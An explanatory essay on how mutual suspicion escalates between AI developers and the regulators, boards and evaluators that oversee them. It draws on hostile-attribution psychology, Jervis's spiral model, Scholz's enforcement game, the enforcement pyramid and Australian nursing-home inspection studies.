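# Hostile attribution spirals between AI developers and the bodies that oversee them

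## How suspicion between a company and its overseer grows

Several kinds of bodies oversee companies that develop advanced AI systems. Regulators can legally demand documents and levy fines. A government department that buys a company's models can attach conditions to the sale, as the Pentagon could with Anthropic. Outside evaluators test models, boards of directors can dismiss a chief executive, and internal safety teams review models before release. Nearly all of these bodies depend on the company for much of what they know. For example, they read an incident report without having attended the meeting where someone decided when to send it. They must therefore guess the company's motives from its conduct, and the company must guess theirs in much the same way.

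In an invented case, a developer finds that a software update has switched off one of its safety filters for some users. The rules give it three days to report the fault, but it sends the report on day twelve. The company explains that its engineers spent a week working out whether the fault was serious enough to count. That may be true, but a company that had hoped to fix the fault quietly and then became afraid to hide it could give the same explanation. The regulator has to choose between phoning the company with clearer guidance and formally demanding its internal messages.

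Suppose the regulator sends the formal demand, and the delay really was due to confusion. The managers, who think they owned up to an honest mistake, now have to decide whether the demand is routine or the start of a prosecution. They call in lawyers, the lawyers tell the engineers to write less down, and the next incident report is shorter and later than the first. The regulator sees this as a sign that the company has something to hide.

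In a hostile attribution spiral, each side takes the other's defensive response to suspected hostility as proof of hostility. The term combines "hostile attribution", from the psychology of aggressive children, with the "spiral model", from the study of how wars start. It is not a standard term among scholars of regulation.

### Hostile attribution

Hostile attribution means reading an ambiguous act as intended to harm or deceive. In 1980, William Nasby and colleagues described a tendency to attribute hostile intent to others. Kenneth Dodge published the first experiments in a long series that same year, and looks back on them in *Children's Defensive Mindset* (2024). Boys aged 7 to 12, half of them chronically aggressive, imagined scenes such as a classmate spilling milk on their lap, and explained why the classmate had done it. The boys said they would retaliate 60% of the time when they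 thought the act was deliberate, and 26% of the time when they thought it was an accident. The aggressive boys saw hostility 25% of the time and the others 17%.

Dodge also staged a real provocation. Each boy worked on a puzzle for a prize, took a break, and heard a recording over an intercom that he believed was his rival coming in to look at the puzzle. In one version the rival announced that he would mess it up, in another he tried to help and dropped it, and in the third he made a neutral remark before a crash. Dodge then left each boy alone with the rival's half-finished puzzle and filmed him. After the openly hostile version, 47% of the aggressive boys and 40% of the rest took revenge. Nobody did after the accident. The two groups differed clearly only after the unexplained crash, when 20% of the aggressive boys and 7% of the others retaliated. Most late reports and demands for documents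 are similarly unexplained.

The link between hostile readings and aggression is well established but modest. Verhoef and colleagues pooled 219 effect sizes from studies of children and found a mean of 0.33 standard deviations, which *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment Among Adolescents* (2025) describes as small to moderate. When Dodge and a colleague watched boys in play groups, hostile readings correlated with angry retaliation (0.20) but hardly at all with aggression in pursuit of some gain (0.05). So a company that fights a rule because it costs money may not have misread the overseer's intentions.

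Reading hostility into someone's actions does not always lead to an attack. Depressed children in a later study suspected their peers much as aggressive children did, but they thought hitting back was a bad idea and withdrew. A company that responded this way would make fewer voluntary disclosures rather than sue, and an overseer could easily miss the change.

Threat seems to make the bias worse. Dodge and Somberg (1987), in *Hostile attributional biases among aggressive boys are exacerbated under conditions of threats*, tested 65 boys in relaxed and threatening conditions and reported that the aggressive boys' bias was stronger under threat. The bias is also slow to change. Fast Track, a ten-year programme for aggressive children that Dodge helped to run, had no effect on hostile attribution after one year and a small one (0.14 standard deviations) after three. AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues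 (2024), in *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias*, reviewed trials of training meant to replace hostile interpretations with benign ones, and found too little evidence that it reduces aggressive behaviour. Participants reported being less aggressive, but other measures barely changed. This leaves some doubt about how much hostile interpretation causes aggression.

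### Why people under scrutiny suspect more

Kramer (1994), in *The Sinister Attribution Error*, extended the question to adults in organisations. The error is the habit of seeing personal and malevolent motives in other people's acts that the evidence does not support. In Kramer's explanation, people who feel that others are judging them become self-conscious, overestimate how much others notice them, and then take neutral events as aimed at them. Kramer's example is a colleague who passes in the corridor on a Monday without saying hello. The colleague may be angry about something that happened on Friday, or may be brooding over a traffic ticket. A careful observer would not assume either, but someone unsure of their own standing treats the silence as a clue about it.

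This account at least loosely fits both sides of a new regulatory relationship. The company knows that officials are evaluating it, and the officials may work for a young agency whose critics are waiting for it to look weak or clumsy.

To test the effect of being new, Kramer's first study compared 204 students on a two-year MBA course, half of them just arrived and half starting their second year. They read eight vignettes. In one, a fellow student borrows five dollars for lunch. The following term, the borrower chats pleasantly with a ten-dollar bill in hand but never mentions the loan. The students rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the borrower had forgotten the loan, and how likely it was that the borrower had never been serious about repaying it.

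Newcomers rated the personal explanations 3.62 on average, and second-years rated them 3.44. The difference of 0.18 points is statistically significant but tiny. There was a larger gap among newcomers, who averaged 3.92 when the culprit was a second-year and 3.33 when the culprit was another newcomer. All groups found the innocent explanations more likely than the personal ones (4.68 against 3.53 overall). Students who leaned towards the personal explanations were also more suspicious of their classmates in general, but the correlation of 0.56 doesn't show which came first. Business students judging an unpaid lunch loan are also in a very different situation from an agency judging an incident report.

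The second study is more striking because Kramer knew for certain that the suspicion was false. Fifty-six students sat in a dark room, each with a joystick, watching a dot of light on a screen. Kramer told them that everyone would earn the same while the dot stayed in the centre, and that anyone who pulled it into their own segment would earn more at the others' expense. Students reported cheating, but the joysticks did nothing and the dot never moved. A stationary light in the dark seems to drift because the viewer's eyes move.

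Some students worked in front of a running video camera that they believed would show how well they were coping. During a break halfway through, some wrote down what they thought the others' motives and strategies were, while the rest wrote about their experience with computers. Students on camera rated their suspicion of the group at 5.21 out of 7, against 4.28 for those off camera. Among students off camera, those who wrote about motives counted about 64 instances of cheating on average, compared with about 35 for those who wrote about computers. Writing about motives also made students more confident that they had judged the others correctly (5.10 against 4.46). Afterwards, all the students who had been on camera said it had made no difference to them.

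The numbers come from 14 students per condition who could not speak to each other during the task, so they are weak evidence about institutions. Still, the writing result is uncomfortable for enforcement teams and corporate legal departments, because part of their job is to write memos about what the other side is up to.

Institutions have safeguards that individuals lack, such as colleagues, files and chains of approval, but these may not prevent bias. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on foreign policy choices. Groups were just as prone as individuals to see intention behind harmful acts and to mark down an offer because an opponent made it, which is called "reactive devaluation". Putting a leader in charge did not help much, and neither did a flat structure or a more diverse membership. These were experimental groups,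 not agencies with a legal duty to give reasons, but the result removes the most obvious objection to applying individual psychology to organisations, which is that groups cancel out their members' biases. Dodge suggests that the same mindset may explain conflict in workplaces and between states, but has tested it only in individuals and offers the wider claim as a subject for research.

### When the suspicion is right

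None of this research implies that suspicion is generally a mistake. Kramer borrows a distinction between rational distrust, which rests on a specific history of dealings with someone, and irrational distrust, which people hold whatever the history. Between a company and its overseer, distrust is warranted when it rests on a record of broken commitments or concealment and changes with the evidence. An agency that a company has deceived twice has good grounds for suspicion, but that suspicion would no longer be warranted if the agency kept assuming deceit through ten years of clean audits.

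Suspicious people can also be good at their work. Dodge found that aggressive children are better than most at detecting real hostility from slight cues, but have trouble recognising good intentions. Kramer says the real question about distrust is "How much is enough?" and that vigilance may be prudent in highly political organisations, where misplaced trust is damaging.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of this problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). A course handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, describes the argument as two opposite errors. In the spiral model, one state punishes another, believing this will improve the other's behaviour. The other state, frightened or angry, behaves worse. The first concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder, and two states with only minor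 differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, one state makes concessions, believing these will improve the other's behaviour. The other state, which really does have large ambitions, concludes that threats work and demands more. When the first state finally stands firm, the other does not believe it.

The two models give contrary advice for what may look like the same situation. If the spiral model applies, the regulator in the invented case should pick up the phone. If the deterrence model applies, a friendly call is the worst thing it can do. The handout lists conditions that help to tell them apart, and they carry over to regulation fairly well:

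- Does the other side want more than it admits? A company that asks for a clearer deadline, and privately wants no duty to report at all, will take an extension as a sign of weakness.
- Is the complaint legitimate? Giving way to a fair complaint sets a narrower precedent than giving way to an unfair one.
- How strong is the other side? A strong party is more likely to think that its pressure produced the concession.
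- Does the concession add to the other side's power? An extra week does not. An exemption from inspection does, because the overseer will know less in every later dispute.

The handout makes an exception for aggressors who do not know that they are aggressors, because firmness can provoke them. This might describe a company convinced that it is the responsible one in its industry, or an agency convinced that it alone speaks for the public.

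*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the absence of any sovereign above states, which makes cooperation hard even for states content with the status quo. Companies and regulators, by contrast, have courts and legislatures above them. A judge can order disclosure and settle who was right, which no one could do for the rival states of 1914. But the regulator also holds powers that the company lacks, so the two are rarely equals in the way that rival states can be.

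In regulation, too little suspicion is called capture, a state in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public, because of reward, dependence or shared outlook. On shared outlook, Kramer suggests that where relations are already warm, dwelling on other people's motives might produce a "benign attribution error", in which people trust more than they should. An inspector who likes the engineers and has spent years hearing their side could attribute the report on day twelve to confusion because they had explained every earlier lapse the same way. To try to avoid both too much and too little suspicion, regulatory scholars have turned to the theory of repeated games and to the enforcement pyramid, a policy of starting with persuasion and moving to harsher sanctions only when persuasion fails.

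### The loop, step by step

In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera defines a spiral as any self-reinforcing conflict process and complains that Jervis never spelled out its elements. Between a company and its overseer, the four elements are an ambiguous act, a worst-case reading, a defensive response and an apparent confirmation.

The report on day twelve is the ambiguous act, because either an honest company or a deceitful one might have sent it.

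Several ordinary habits of mind favour the worst-case reading. *Do You See What I'm Dealing with Here?* (Irvine, 2014) describes them from a workplace mediator's point of view. People tend to explain other people's bad conduct by character and their own by circumstances. An official might blame a staff shortage for their own missed deadline, but blame the company's character when the company misses one. Taking a side makes this worse. In an experiment that Irvine describes, law students and lawyers were randomly assigned to the plaintiff or the defendant in the same accident case and asked to predict the damages. Those on the plaintiff's side expected $14,000 to $21,000 more.

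Each side then responds defensively, in ways that usually seem sensible to it. The regulator wants the internal messages before anyone deletes them, and the company wants a lawyer to read whatever it sends. Each step gives the other side another ambiguous act to interpret. Kramer warns that even formal procedures meant to restore trust can have this effect, because they imply that ordinary dealings are no longer good enough.

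The company's response then seems to confirm the regulator's suspicion. According to the MIT handout, people underestimate how aggressive their own conduct looks. They also believe that the other side's behaviour forced them into it, and they assume that the other side knows this. So when the company becomes guarded after receiving the demand, the regulator feels vindicated, because it concludes that the company was always going to be guarded rather than that the demand made it so.

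In Irvine's main case, a senior healthcare professional accused her new manager of bullying, citing eight pages of incidents that ranged from furious outbursts to a missing agenda. She raised a formal grievance and had been off sick for a year by the time the two reached mediation. After four meetings, they wrote a joint letter to senior management about concerns they shared. Irvine puts part of the blame on the formal procedure for freezing everyone's perspective "at their lowest ebb". This is one case, told by a mediator who wants employers to try mediation first and who jokes about the conflict of interest. Irvine also says that some bullying is real and that investigation and punishment are sometimes appropriate.

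A side can also break the loop by choosing what to respond to. In Dodge's account of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy received a conciliatory message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and a much harsher one the next morning. Kennedy answered the first and ignored the second. A regulator has a similar choice when a company's engineers are candid and its lawyers are not.

### How far suspicion should rise

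Some growth in suspicion is simply correct reasoning, and a small calculation shows how much. Suppose an official thinks at the outset that there is a 20% chance that the company is hostile, meaning that it is willing to deceive. The official also thinks that a hostile company would report a given fault late with probability 0.6, and a benign one with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability after one late report:

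(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 ÷ 0.36 = 33%

A second late report, treated the same way, raises the figure to 50%. The official has made no error. Late reports are twice as common among companies with something to hide, so two of them can raise a mild doubt this far even when both have innocent explanations.

A second official starts at the same 20% but misjudges what a late report reveals, thinking that a hostile company would report late with probability 0.9 and a benign one with probability only 0.1. This official's estimate of the probability of hostility rises to 69% after one late report and 95% after two. Both officials saw the same two reports, but the second is nearly certain the company is hostile because they wrongly believe that benign companies hardly ever miss deadlines.

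The suspicion also lasts. Suppose the company now behaves well, in ways that are twice as likely from a benign company as from a hostile one, and both officials weigh this correctly. The first official's estimate returns to 20% after two such acts, but the second's takes seven. If the second official regards good behaviour as public relations that a hostile company would do just as readily, no number of good acts will change that official's estimate.

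The calculation also makes a subtler mistake, which drives the spiral: it treats the second act as fresh evidence. Suppose the second act was instead the company's decision to route everything through lawyers after the regulator's formal demand. Most companies would do that, honest or not. If the probability is 0.6 in either case, the act carries no information about honesty, and the official should stay at 33%. An official who forgets about the demand will count the use of lawyers as a second sign of dishonesty and go to 50%. By acting on its suspicion, the regulator has then increased it. A second late report caused by the same unclear rule as the first should also count for less than a separate lapse would.

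### Telling a spiral from warranted distrust

Three questions help to sort any real dispute, and each one corresponds to a way in which the calculation can go wrong.

An overseer who treats a falsified test record as hostile has made no attribution error, because the act is not ambiguous. Late reports, refusals to sign a contract term and subpoenas usually are ambiguous. An act's ambiguity should be judged by what the side interpreting it knew at the time, since later disclosures often make the act look clearer than it was.

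Warranted distrust changes with the evidence, easing when the other side behaves well and growing when it behaves badly. If a company keeps its next three commitments and the agency's view of it doesn't change, or if an agency drops a charge and the company calls this a tactic, the suspicion no longer rests on the record. Checking whether views change with the evidence also reveals capture, in which the agency discounts bad news about the company.

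*Did the response worsen the other side's conduct?* The answer helps show which of Jervis's two models fits. If the company became more secretive because of the formal demand, the case fits the spiral model. If it began to report on time, the deterrence model fits better and firmness was right. This is the hardest question to answer because it requires guessing what the company would have done without the demand. *Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy, 1983) gives particular attention to this difficulty in the study of wars, where scholars struggle to show both that a government misperceived its rival and that the misperception affected the outcome. Historians can often read the private papers of both governments, but the evidence in disputes between AI companies and their overseers is mostly public statements and court filings, which each side wrote with the other in mind.

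## Why the conditions for cooperation are also the conditions for capture

Applying every rule to every company in the same way can cause a good deal of resentment, even when an overseer does it to avoid a spiral by giving nobody reason to take a citation personally. *Going by the Book* (Bardach and Kagan, 1982) describes an American aluminium company whose attitude to safety even a union safety officer thought good. Each year, inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, visited its plants 30 to 50 times and issued about 225 citations.

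At one smelter, an inspector required a second exit from the workers' lunchrooms, applying a rule meant for restaurants and other public gathering places. OSHA reasoned that molten aluminium might spill into the side corridor, start a fire and trap the people eating. Nothing like that had happened in the plant's 15 years, and the walls were cinder block, so only the wooden door could burn. Ten new exits would cost $60,000, which the company's safety director wanted to spend on more likely dangers.

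Bardach and Kagan also interviewed officials, and drafted a reply that one of them might give. The official would say that OSHA oversees almost five million workplaces, and a manual with rules suited to each would be too big for an inspector to carry. A company can apply for a waiver, but the inspector cannot grant one on the spot, because companies would then try to manipulate, bribe or intimidate inspectors. Bardach and Kagan think both sides are right. A rule can do more good than harm across the country and still make no sense in one lunchroom, and managers form their opinion of the regulator from what happens in the lunchroom.

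*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) discusses Bardach and Kagan's claim that mostly punitive enforcement produces an organised culture of resistance, in which companies teach each other how to fight back. Firms look for loopholes, the state writes narrower rules to close them, and inspectors end up citing small, visible violations while missing larger dangers.

Inspectors also learn less if they behave like tough law enforcers. During John Braithwaite's fieldwork, coal mine safety managers would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and point to the files that proved it, but they told tough inspectors little of this kind. The managers also had a selfish reason to talk, since an agency is least likely to punish the people who help it, but that reason disappears if the agency never punishes anyone. These observations come from interviews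 and site visits, and Bardach and Kagan admit that the horror stories people tell about regulators may not be typical.

### The enforcement game

An overseer therefore seems to need both flexibility and a threat. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, used game theory to work out how the two can be combined. In each round, a firm either complies with the purpose of a rule or evades it. The regulator is either flexible, overlooking technical violations, or strict, enforcing the rule to the letter. Neither knows the other's choice until the round is over.

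Scholz investigated two air pollution cases in California. In one district, a manufacturer and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut hydrocarbon emissions more than the legally required scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gas) would have. For illustration, Scholz puts the reduction at 100 tons a year and the cost at $2 million. In another district, a firm fought the agency over a similar rule, installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it as inefficiently as it could. Emissions fell by 75 tons at best, and the firm probably paid more than $3 million.

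Both sides did better in the first district, but each had to risk being exploited by the other. The firm could have exaggerated how much its alternative would achieve. The agency could have waited for the firm to spend the money and then demanded the scrubber as well. Both were so nervous that the firm reported its progress in formal letters, and officials would discuss those letters only unofficially, by phone.

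The arithmetic is easier with the values 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are common in textbook versions of this kind of game. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher is better.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm complies** | 3, 3 (voluntary compliance) | 0, 5 (harassment) |
| **Firm evades** | 5, 0 (opportunism) | 1, 1 (legal battle) |

If the two meet only once, the firm does better by evading no matter what the regulator does: it gets 5 instead of 3 with a flexible regulator, and 1 instead of 0 with a strict one. The regulator does better by being strict for the same reason, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

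The outcome can change if they expect to meet again. In Scholz's proposal, the regulator plays tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, and from then on it is strict if the firm evaded in the previous round and flexible if the firm complied. Whether this keeps the firm honest depends on how much the firm cares about the future. Let *w* be the weight that the firm puts on the next round compared with this one, so that a payoff of 3 next time is worth 3*w* now. The weight reflects both the ordinary preference for money sooner and the chance that there will be a next round at all. A firm facing a tit-for-tat regulator can then compare two totals:

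Always comply: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − *w*)

Always evade: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

Complying is at least as good when *w* is one half or more. But a cleverer firm would evade in one round, comply in the next while the regulator punishes it, and evade again once the regulator has relaxed. Over each pair of rounds it gets 5 and then 0, where an honest firm gets 3 and then 3. Honesty is at least as good when

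3 + 3*w* ≥ 5, or *w* ≥ 2/3.

Scholz applied the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games to regulation. Axelrod had shown that if neither of these strategies does better than steady cooperation against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does. With these payoffs, cooperation therefore holds only if the firm values the next round at least two thirds as much as the current one.

Scholz's own pollution figures give a lower threshold of one half. From a cost of capital of about 20% a year, he estimated *w* at 0.8 for an average industrial company, which is above both thresholds. But *w* is lower for a firm close to bankruptcy or one that expects the regulator to lose interest. It also falls when the regulator is slow to find out what the firm did. If finding out takes two years instead of one, the effective weight is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, just under two thirds, and with the payoffs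 in the table the firm can profit by cheating every other round.

### When one side misreads the other

So far, each side has known exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that the firm complies in the first year but the regulator wrongly concludes that it evaded. In the second year the regulator is strict, while the firm, which has seen only flexibility, still complies. In the third year the firm evades in response to the strictness, while the regulator is flexible in response to the firm's compliance. In the fourth year they switch again. Each side is responding to the other's last move, as the strategy requires, so nothing in the strategy ends the alternation, and each averages 2.5 a year instead of 3.

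A second mistake can end the run, or turn it into one where both sides punish each other every year. Over the long term, two tit-for-tat players who sometimes misread each other spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the table and average a payoff of 2.25. Making mistakes rarer does not raise this average, because only another mistake can end a run.

This is a simplified version of the hostile attribution spiral, and real ones may be worse. The calculation treats mistakes as random and equally likely in both directions, but in the experiments with aggressive boys and with students on camera, people under threat or observation leaned towards suspicion.

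The usual repair is forgiveness. If each side overlooks one apparent offence in six, chosen at random, each year of a run has a one-in-six chance of being the last. But a firm that knows the regulator does this can exploit it. If the regulator overlooks a share *q* of evasions, a firm that cheats every other round gets 5 when it cheats and an average of 3*q*, instead of 0, in the next round. With *w* at 0.8, steady compliance is worth 3 + 2.4 = 5.4 over two rounds and alternating is worth 5 + 2.4*q*, so the firm does better by alternating once *q* is above one sixth. A very patient firm would keep complying with *q* up to one third. If *w* is exactly two thirds, any forgiveness makes alternating the better choice.

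Some firms do take advantage of leniency. Many OSHA inspectors told Bardach and Kagan about at least one firm that had cheated them after its earlier cooperation had led them to inspect it casually. An agency could instead withdraw cooperation permanently after a certain number of lapses. Scholz points out that this discourages petty cheating but leaves a blacklisted firm with no reason to improve.

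Small penalties may work better than harsh ones or none. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, argues that because each side may mistake the other's conduct for non-cooperation, intermediate punishments can soften the effects of such errors. A regulator that is unsure about a late report can issue a warning. If its suspicion is wrong, the company has lost little and has less to retaliate for.

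### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite built a general policy out of graded responses. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion, the response regulators use most, at its wide base. In their main example, if persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator eases off.

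One reason for starting at the bottom is that companies differ, and so do the people in them. Firms in Scholz's model care only about costs. But Braithwaite had interviewed managers in mining, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and found that many did expensive things because the law required them, even when the risk of punishment was close to zero. Treating such people as crooks insults them. One administrator complained that one agency's inspectors "always assume the worst". However, managers who are thinking about money can easily exploit a regulator who only persuades, and the same manager may be conscientious one month and calculating the next. A regulator using the pyramid doesn't need to know in advance which kind it is dealing with, because the company's response to mild treatment provides some evidence.

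Chester Bowles, who had worked on American price controls during the Second World War, guessed that about 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would always disobey, and the other 75% would comply as long as the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. This suggests that persuasion depends on other companies seeing that regulators will use tougher penalties when it fails.

Another reason is credibility. An agency whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, and broadcasters know that. A range of sanctions lets the agency match its response to the offence. It also means a company gains less by stalling, since without that range it can often hold out for a more lenient deal.

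Ayres and Braithwaite also predict that the more severe the top sanction, the less often a regulator will need it. As suggestive evidence, they cite Braithwaite's study with Peter Grabosky of 96 Australian regulators. One group had enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks, but rarely or never used them. The threat alone may have been enough, or these regulators may have been too friendly with their industries to act. The study could not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

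### The same conditions support capture

Grabosky and Braithwaite also found that agencies were more likely to prefer cooperation to prosecution if they oversaw fewer companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same companies, and hired a large share of their inspectors from the industry. Scholz's model predicts this pattern, because all four conditions make it likelier that the same people will meet again, but anyone who suspects capture would expect the same pattern.

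Ayres and Braithwaite accept that repeated contact encourages both cooperation and capture. It gives each side a reason to protect the relationship, but it also gives a corrupt official and a corrupt firm time to sound each other out at little risk. They compare this to police work, where corruption is more common in squads that deal with the same gambling or prostitution businesses year after year than among officers who investigate burglaries and murders.

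An agency can be captured without being bribed. In Scholz's pollution example, strict enforcement gains the agency 25 more tons of emission cuts whether the firm complies or evades. If the agency values the political support it gets for being lenient more than those 25 tons, it will be lenient every time, and the firm's best reply is to evade every time. For a while, an outsider might struggle to tell this agency from one that is flexible because the firm deserves it.

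Regulators have traditionally defended against capture by rotating inspectors between regions and sites and by limiting what an inspector can decide alone. Rotation helps prevent corrupt bargains, but it also ends honest working relationships just as the two sides have learned to interpret each other's behaviour. Inspectors who work inside a company, as some bank examiners do, have the best chance of understanding its staff but are also the most exposed to their outlook.

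Limits on discretion have a similar drawback. Taking away an inspector's power to waive rules stops dishonest companies from buying leniency, but it also stops the inspector from offering leniency to honest ones. OSHA's imagined spokesman defended this tradeoff in the lunchroom case. Many of the people a rule protects would agree. Scholz's later article reports that such groups prefer inspectors to cite every violation they see, even where flexible enforcement would protect them better, because they mistrust official discretion.

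### Tripartism and its critics

Ayres and Braithwaite would leave the regulator wide discretion and have a third party watch how the regulator uses it. Tripartism gives a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. In a factory, for example, an elected union safety representative would walk round with the inspector, attend the closing meeting, receive the report, and be able to take the company to court if the inspector decided not to. At the time, most Australian states were reforming workplace safety along these lines.

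In *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) think that regulators can be closer to firms when a third party is on guard, and that some capture is even desirable. They treat capture as a matter of degree. Lobbying leads the regulator to give some weight to the firm's payoff as well as its own, which makes it less inclined to harass a firm that complies, but also less inclined to punish one that evades. If the regulator's sympathy is just strong enough to stop the harassment, the two sides can move from a legal battle to voluntary compliance, and both gain. But if it is strong enough to stop the punishment too, the firm evades and the public loses.

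Suppose the regulator looks only at the current round and gives weight *a* to the firm's payoff and the remaining weight to its own. With the payoffs in the table, it stops wanting to punish evaders once *a* passes one fifth but still wants to harass compliant firms until *a* passes two fifths, so capture does harm before it does any good. The order can reverse if the regulator gains little from harassment, which Ayres and Braithwaite believe is often the case.

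A third party can also fix the problem. At *a* = 0.45, the regulator no longer wants to harass a compliant firm, but it gets 2.25 from letting an evader off and only 1 from punishing one. If a public interest group can use embarrassment or a lawsuit to reduce the regulator's payoff from leniency toward evaders by more than 1.25, the regulator will punish evaders again and still treat compliant firms well.

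All of this depends on the group doing its job. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the 1992 book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the subtle and varied ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite agree that firms can capture or corrupt these groups, and that many groups will have private interests. For example, a trade union serves its members, and an association of car rental firms, which they suggest as one guardian of car quality, represents those firms.

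They rely on competition to protect against a captured group. Rival groups could challenge for its seat, and rival candidates within the group could accuse its leaders of selling out. They take the idea from the economic theory of contestable markets, in which a monopolist keeps prices low for fear that a competitor will enter. But they acknowledge that few real markets work this way, so it would be optimistic to assume that advocacy does.

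Weak groups may cause a different problem. *Tripartism* cites the political scientist Joel Rogers's argument that a group with an uncertain future (in Scholz's terms, one with a low *w*) has every reason to take what it can now. Scholz adds that groups which benefit from a regulation can threaten officials with bad publicity or accusations of favouritism until strict enforcement becomes the safe choice for officials, whatever the firm does. A third party could therefore set off a spiral by treating every act of flexibility as capture. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical and call for trials to test where it holds.

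### What the models leave out about AI

Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI systems, so an overseer will deal with the same ones repeatedly, which makes both cooperation and capture easier. In Scholz's basic model, the agency plays a separate game with each firm, and firms do not act together. A few large developers would find it easier to resist together, and Scholz notes that a well-organised industry can negotiate a lower standard with an agency that oversees only that industry. The severest sanctions, at the top of the pyramid, may also be hard to use. Suspending one of a few suppliers would hurt its customers, who may include the government, much as closing a television station would upset viewers.

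Rapid change also makes cooperation harder to sustain. In Scholz's model, cooperation spreads gradually as firms try out strategies and copy rivals who do better, which requires fairly stable laws, technologies and payoffs. If a firm expects cooperation to stop benefiting it later, it has less reason to cooperate now. An AI developer convinced that the next generation of models will decide who leads the market may treat the present round as almost the last, whatever its cost of capital. Yet Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators must rely more on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. AI regulators may therefore have to depend on cooperation when rapid change makes it fragile.

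The models also assume that the regulator eventually finds out what the firm did. Scholz recognises that if the regulator never does, the firm has every incentive to cheat. Because AI overseers get so much of their information from developers, a developer can affect how soon they learn what happened and how an ambiguous fault looks to them when they do. A public interest group would have the same problem. Ayres and Braithwaite say that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no information of its own, and suggest public money for technical advisers. In AI, those advisers would need access to the AI models, and many of the people qualified to do the work are employed by the developers or may hope to be.

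## Nursing homes and workplaces: the effects of trust and of toughness

In Scholz's model, a regulator can be strict or flexible, but there is only one kind of strictness. A real inspector, though, can enforce a rule to the letter while assuming either that the manager made an honest mistake or that the manager is a crook. Researchers in Australia had an unusual chance to see whether this difference matters.

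In 1987, after a series of scandals, Australia's federal government took over the inspection of nursing homes from the states. It introduced 31 new standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. John Braithwaite, one of the two designers of the enforcement pyramid, studied the new system for years with Toni Makkai, Valerie Braithwaite and others. In *Regulating Aged Care*, Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) say that they favoured responsive regulation before they began, so their measurements deserve scrutiny.

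### How the researchers measured compliance

At least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. They rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, and then went through the ratings with the home's managers. The researchers added up the ratings to give each home a score from 0 (no compliance) to 31 (full compliance).

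Many of the standards were vague. One called for a homelike environment, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, had thought nobody could rate such standards consistently. To check, they sent an experienced nurse into 50 homes at the same time as the government team and forbade them to discuss the standards with each other. The reliability of the total scores was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even on the homelike environment standard, the nurse and the team gave the same rating in 88% of homes. The check only compared inspectors from the same state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that ratings differed between states.

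Inspectors visited 410 homes over about two years, and the researchers interviewed the directors of nursing, who ran them. The inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The second visit showed the researchers which homes had improved, making the study more useful than a simple survey.

### What went with improvement

Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, compared several explanations using data from 192 of the homes, and praise best predicted a home's second score. Inspectors reported how often they used eight kinds of encouragement, such as giving credit where it was due. Among homes with the same first score, each extra point on this praise scale went with a second score 0.62 points higher (standard error 0.19). A typical difference in praise between teams (one standard deviation, or 2.43 points) went with a difference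 of about 1.5 points out of 31. The average home already met 23 standards, so this gain is worthwhile but modest.

Perceived fairness predicted improvement less well than advocates of fairness would expect. Makkai and Braithwaite combined into one measure directors' views on whether inspectors were consistent, unbiased, respectful of their rights, open to correction and willing to listen. Directors who thought the process fair were much happier with it (a correlation of 0.54), but their homes did not improve noticeably more. When they tested each part separately, only directors' sense of having had a say predicted improvement. Even that result is a little uncertain, because directors answered the questions after the second inspection, and those whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners.

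Fear of punishment did not predict improvement either. The researchers asked directors how likely they thought detection and punishment were, and how badly each of five sanctions would hurt, from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. Braithwaite and Makkai, in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), had already found some sign that homes complied better when their chief executives expected inspectors to detect breaches, but no sign that the likelihood or severity of punishment made a difference. Makkai and Braithwaite, in *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994), followed the homes over time and again found partial support for the idea that expecting detection improves compliance.

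In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai found that compliance improved after inspections in which managers believed officials had treated them as trustworthy. They take this as support for a strategy like the enforcement pyramid.

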